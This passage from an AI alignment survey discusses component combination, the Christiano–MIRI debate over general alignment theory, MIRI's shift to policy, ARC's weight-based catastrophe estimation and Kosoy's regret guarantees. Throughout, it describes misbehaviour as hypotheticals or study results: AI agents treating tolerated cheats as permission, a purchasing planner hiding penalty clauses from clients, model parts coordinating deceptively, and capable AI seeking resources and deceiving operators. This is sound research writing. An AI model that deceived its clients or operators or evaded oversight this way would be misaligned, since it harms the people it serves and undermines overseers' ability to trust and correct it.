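Studies of identical agents are good evidence that combining components matters, because the agents' behaviour changes while their weights stay the same. They are weaker evidence about combining a learner with a search program or a theorem prover, because a tree search can't leave a problem for its colleagues, take an accepted cheat as permission, or change its behaviour when made the safety lead. The problem of gaps between narrow jobs does carry over. The coders each finished a module and nobody checked the patients, just as Harrow's predictor and planner each met a specification that didn't cover lying.

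Srinivasan and colleagues also cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that is closer in one respect, because it combined different models. It showed that an attacker can use individually safe models together for harmful tasks that neither performs reliably alone, though in that case the attacker combined them deliberately to cause harm.

A direct test would start with a safe learner and add a safe search, a safe prover, or both. Suppose the learner alone harms one client in 10,000, and adding either component raises this to two. If their effects simply add up, the full system should harm three. If it harms 100, the components interact. For instance, clients might stop reading plans that come with a proof, and miss the rare bad ones the search picks. Repeating the test with stronger components, such as a larger search, would show whether the interaction gets worse.

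A system might therefore be unsafe even if every technique in it had an aligned counterpart. The counterparts would also have to stay safe when combined in the ways developers actually combine them. Combining components can also make up for an unsafe one, as when Lean rejects invalid proofs from an untrusted prover. So a technique doesn't need an aligned counterpart if developers can contain or replace the unsafe version.

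Combining components safely can also have its own overhead. If Finch buys the same predictor and planner and connects them in the simplest way, managers will approve 90% of its proposals, compared with 70% of those from Harrow, whose planner avoids deception.

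## Separate solutions or one general theory

Making each technique safe and then testing every combination is a lot of work, and it starts again whenever somebody invents a new technique. Harrow could instead try one of two more general strategies. It could look for a procedure that turns whatever AI Finch is running into one that serves its clients. Or it could ignore Finch's design, work out from first principles how an ideal buyer would reason, and build that. Christiano's programme lies between making each technique safe and finding a general procedure. MIRI worked for years on the first-principles approach.

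### What Christiano and MIRI disagreed about

In 2017, Taylor set out the disagreement as a list of intuitions, and checked MIRI's side with Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time. Both sides agreed that a very capable AI could have worthless goals, that it would probably seek resources and deceive its operators, and that fixing one such failure at a time would only lead to others.

MIRI thought that people who are confused about a problem should find the algorithm behind it. Minimax, for example, is an idealised version of what people do when they think ahead in a board game, and a person can follow why a program that uses it chooses a move. MIRI hoped to find something similar for reasoning in general. If a developer instead trains a network to guess which mathematical statements are true, the network may guess well, but the developer still doesn't know how to reason about unproved statements,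 because any method the network has learned is hidden in its weights.

Taylor explained the danger by dividing a system's reasoning into two levels. AlphaGo's designers understood its tree search and its training, but not what its network did to pick promising moves. MIRI expected that the first AI systems able to change the world's strategic situation would need good long-range planning, and that ordinary AI research would produce this planning inside networks, along with goals nobody had chosen. The later worry about mesa-optimizers is much the same. Soares said he would be less worried if nobody could build powerful AI without understanding good reasoning.

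The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the assumption about general planning. AlphaGo evaluates the consequences of moves without any model of the physical world, and the first AI systems with a decisive effect might be similarly limited.

Christiano argued that because safety researchers are a small minority in AI, they are unlikely to discover a better way to build it, so they should learn to use whatever works. If an unaligned system is powerful for some reason, they should look for an aligned system that is powerful for the same reason. For example, if gradient descent produces competence by optimising a measure of competence, they could try to optimise a measure of competence and alignment together.

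He also suspected that good reasoning is messy like biology, with a few large principles and an enormous amount of detail. If so, a machine will usually have to learn it. Some of MIRI's problems might also be avoidable. People manage their everyday affairs without a formal decision theory, so an AI that helps them might not need one either.

The leading AI systems of 2026 fit Christiano's expectation about where capability would come from. As Soares feared, their developers also built them without an explanation of how they reason.

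### One good system or a way to convert them all

Christiano's approach has a hidden "universal quantifier", because it has to succeed for every unaligned design. Taylor worries that finding one good AI system may be far easier than finding a way to convert them all. Suppose there are ten ways to build powerful AI, and each has an independent 80% chance of having an aligned version. At least one of them almost certainly has an aligned version, but the chance that all ten do is only about 11%.

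But a single good system is useful only if it can compete. If the one design that Harrow can align is the eighth best of the ten, its clients will still leave. Harrow mainly needs an aligned version of the strongest design, and the chance of getting one is 80%. Aligning the strongest design is harder than aligning at least one of the ten, but much easier than aligning all of them.

A large enough lead would also change the problem, because the leading project would need only one good system and wouldn't have to match designs that nobody gets to build. According to Taylor, Soares hoped that an aligned project would get far ahead of its rivals through better-understood algorithms, rapid progress or coordination. Another participant in the discussion wanted to build the minimum AI that could stabilise the world's situation, and then take a long time to decide what to do next. If such a project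 lost its lead, however, it would have to compete with every rival again. Christiano's strategy requires more conversions but doesn't depend on being first.

Dai asked Christiano whether he was looking for a single transformation that would, with a constant amount of work, turn any AI into an aligned AI that is just as efficient. Dai thought it obvious that no such transformation exists. Christiano wanted something more modest, a recipe for each research programme that would use the programme's hardware, models and optimisation algorithms to produce a competitive aligned AI with sublinear overhead. He expected recipes to exist for some programmes but not others.

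This makes the general procedure look more like a collection of counterparts, though each one might cover many systems. A counterpart for gradient descent could work for both a network that reads X-rays and one that buys groceries, but it would not help with a hand-written reasoning program.

Dai also pointed out that there might be a recipe for each of two programmes but none for a system that used the products of both. Christiano planned to deal with technique A, then B, then the two together, choosing combinations by guessing which ones developers would deploy. He expected success with A and B to carry over to the combination in many cases. In the experiments with teams of agents, however, tests of a single agent didn't predict what a team would do, which is a reason for caution.

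### An obstruction or many small costs

Christiano's main defence was that the search for a conversion would be informative even if it failed. In his experience, technical problems usually have either a solution or a good reason why there isn't one. Taylor gives an example from statistics. A model's performance can be guaranteed on new data that resembles its training data. No method can give the same guarantee for data that is clearly different, because nothing in the training data shows which models will perform well on it. From that result, researchers can see which assumption they need to add.

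A similar obstruction in alignment would show which requirement to relax, and might persuade people that they have to coordinate. The toy optimisation box was one attempt to get this kind of clear answer. Even a failed search would be useful if it left only a small gap, because the remaining legal and political problem would be easier, as Christiano (2017) notes.

Dai doubted that anyone would find a fundamental obstruction to building efficient aligned AI, because such systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs. They may just require more resources, for reasons that Dai called "messy". An AI that has to consult a person or work out complicated human values has more parts to maintain and more points open to attack than one that makes paperclips. Each new version also risks losing its alignment.

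Suppose there are twelve overheads of this sort, each adding 3%. Compounded, they add 43%. Engineers might reduce any one of them, and no theorem rules that out, but the aligned developer is still far behind.

Dai also objected that a proof about one design would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs, and that developers would assume some other design avoids the problem. Christiano thought a limited result would be enough, because people who accepted that a particular research programme was dangerous could move to another or agree that it needed other safeguards.

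Taylor expected that failure might fall somewhere in between. Researchers would build aligned versions of many algorithms and find each time that they had left out some source of power. They would add it, find another missing, and eventually have good reason to think this would never stop. A commenter objected that nobody knows exactly what an "aligned version" is, so researchers might not recognise failure until an AI turned on them. Taylor answered that failing to make the idea precise would itself be a visible failure.

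There is evidence for both Christiano's view and Dai's. An imperfect evaluator limits how much developers can gain by choosing among a model's answers. This is a small example of an informative obstruction, because it shows that developers need to improve the evaluator or the model, not just the selection rule. The measured downsides of safety training look more like Dai's description. They vary greatly between methods and models, with no sign of a fixed minimum.

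### Would the programmes complement each other?

Christiano interpreted MIRI's agent foundations research as mostly an attempt to align components other than learning. If that is right, the two programmes complement each other, because his would supply safe learning and MIRI's would supply safe deduction and perhaps safe planning. But he also caricatured MIRI's view as the belief that learning leads to doom and people need some other way to build AI, which would make MIRI's programme a replacement for his.

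Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed the MIRI research in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. In the version he found most convincing, even minor mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic, and designers without a satisfying account of reasoning would make many mistakes. He compared the work to basic science, which has often proved useful in ways nobody could have predicted.

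However, Dewey had found no case where a complete theoretical description of an AI system helped anyone fix or design a real one. He gave mature agent foundations research about a 20% chance of helping significantly if there were little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives. His preferred alternative, taken largely from Christiano, was training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, he thought MIRI's theory would add little. He expected some of his assessment to turn out wrong.

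Dai was puzzled that Christiano hadn't contradicted this if he really thought the programmes were complementary. Dai guessed that Christiano saw learning as the hard part and the rest as fairly easy to add, which would make MIRI's work more valuable as a substitute in case learning couldn't be aligned.

The answer depends on whether training can teach a model rules of reasoning that work where nobody can give feedback. If it can do this safely, Dewey's conclusion follows. Taylor suggested that, if it can't, theorists might find an algorithm that discovers such rules but is far too slow to use, and something like ALBA could then distil it into a fast, aligned system. Taylor admitted that this picture was vague. Logical induction is a candidate for the slow algorithm, but it covers only part of what good reasoning requires.

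Christiano's programme needs some theory of its own. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Taylor argued that a formal analysis of amplification required a model of people as reasoners with limited computing power, and that no suitable model existed. Christiano thought that simpler concepts, such as optimisation power, would be enough. He agreed that confidence in any alignment scheme requires a better understanding of deliberation, but he preferred "a more surgical approach" than most people at MIRI, which meant finding out exactly what people need to know about reasoning and studying only that.

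Dai could think of only two ways to become confident in an AI's reasoning. People could understand good reasoning well enough to define it and check that the AI follows the definition, or they could show that the AI reaches nearly the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating in ideal conditions. Christiano wanted to show only that the AI is competent, which experiments can test, and that its reasoning doesn't introduce harmful optimisation, so that people stay in control while they work out what they value. Dai replied that an AI unable to work out what people would value on reflection seems incompetent in a way that may affect other things too.

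### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has since given up on theory as its main strategy. According to MIRI (2024), it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy research had "largely failed". In 2023, MIRI began to prioritize policy and communications over research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments.

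At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, lead author on "Logical Induction". In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes six new papers on technical governance and a sample treaty meant to show that a global halt on frontier AI development is possible.

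This doesn't show that a theory of agency is impossible or useless. MIRI lost hope that anyone in the field would finish in time, including the researchers who work on learning. One commenter on its 2024 update thought this was premature, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity made the search unnecessary, and progress in alignment might be just as sudden.

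The change also affects Christiano's argument that an obstruction would help people coordinate. MIRI turned to governments without such an obstruction, partly because policymakers and the public took the risk more seriously after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 than MIRI had expected.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is working on something close to a general method for trained networks. According to a 2026 account by one of its researchers, ARC hopes to examine a model's computation to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. For Finch's model, that would mean detecting the risk of a hidden penalty clause even if no plan in the sample contains one.

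A single artificial neuron shows how this can work. Suppose it outputs its input *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and *x* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Estimating the average output with a typical error of 0.001 takes about 340,000 random inputs. A formula gives the exact average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without any sampling. For a larger network, ARC calculates the mean, spread and finer features of the numbers in one layer, uses them to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and continues to the output.

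ARC conjectures that for every network architecture, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. It calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. ARC's best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. For inputs that follow a bell curve, its algorithm estimates the average output to a chosen accuracy more efficiently than random sampling.

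These methods must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC illustrates the rule with the numbers below 2³⁰, about half of which have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would give an estimate of 52% for the whole range. ARC's estimator starts from 50% and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives about 50.000002%. If that is badly wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, which someone could find and account for in the estimate.

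Examining a network one neuron at a time can miss deception, because no single neuron can be deceptive but deception can arise from the way neurons interact. ARC therefore wants to divide a model into parts that are simple and can't conspire, meaning they can't coordinate towards a bad outcome. Suppose one part of Finch's model adds a late penalty clause to 1% of plans, and another leaves the penalties out of the client's summary in 1% of plans. Both happen in one plan in 10,000 if the parts are independent, but in one plan in 100 if they always act together. Someone who examined each part alone would see the same 1% in either case.

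In principle, this approach would cover learning and any planner that training produces inside a network. It might also cover an external search, if ARC can extend its estimators from networks to ordinary programs. ARC's results so far are much narrower. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and according to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it.

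Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, examining the finished network would not reveal its structure, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. A safety inspector who receives only the final weights might therefore be unable to use ARC's method.

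Other parts of the plan are missing. Realistic inputs don't follow a bell curve, but ARC is willing to learn about them from samples because nature hasn't been optimised to deceive anyone. ARC has also spent little time recently on what a model should be aligned to. It needs a precise way to distinguish actions that make the world better from actions that only persuade the user that the world is better.

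### Starting from a guarantee

In her learning-theoretic programme, Vanessa Kosoy looks for a guarantee that would make an AI safe, then for algorithms that provably meet it. The guarantees usually concern regret, the difference between an algorithm's total score and the best possible total. If regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the algorithm's average score per decision approaches the best possible. For example, regret is about 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and about 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per decision.

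Ordinary guarantees of this kind assume either that the learner can start again after a mistake or that no mistake is permanent. A learner that tries everything will discover irreversible mistakes, called traps, by making them. If Harrow's model signs a contract that loses it 0.2 points on every later decision, its regret after a million decisions is about 200,000, whatever else it learns.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the AI hand a decision to a person. The person and the AI must be able to take the same actions, such as typing on the same keyboard. Kosoy assumes that the person never falls into a trap and takes the best action at least some of the time. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the person could take in the same situation, and it delegates less as it learns. Kosoy proved that, under these assumptions, the AI avoids traps and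 approaches the best possible performance.

The result can give Harrow more than imitation would. If an experienced buyer picks the best contract only 5% of the time, the model can learn to pick it nearly every time. But the guarantee doesn't apply if no buyer would ever sign the best contract, or if buyers sometimes sign ruinous ones, as they well might when a penalty clause starts in the thirteenth month.

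Kosoy's guarantee covers learning and planning together because it concerns how well an agent acts, not how it chooses its actions. It doesn't yet cover the neural networks developers use. Kosoy expects any reasonable reinforcement learner, including a deep one, to satisfy some bound on regret, but says researchers understand deep learning too poorly to prove much about it.

Most such proofs also need the AI to begin with a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, but no AI can hold a complete description of a world that contains the computer it runs on. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this, by allowing a hypothesis to describe some things and leave others open. Harrow's model could include the hypothesis that a supplier never delivers on Sundays without assuming anything about the supplier's prices. One critic worried that the method might need too much computation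 to be practical. Kosoy saw no reason to expect that, and pointed to efficient algorithms for some simple special cases.
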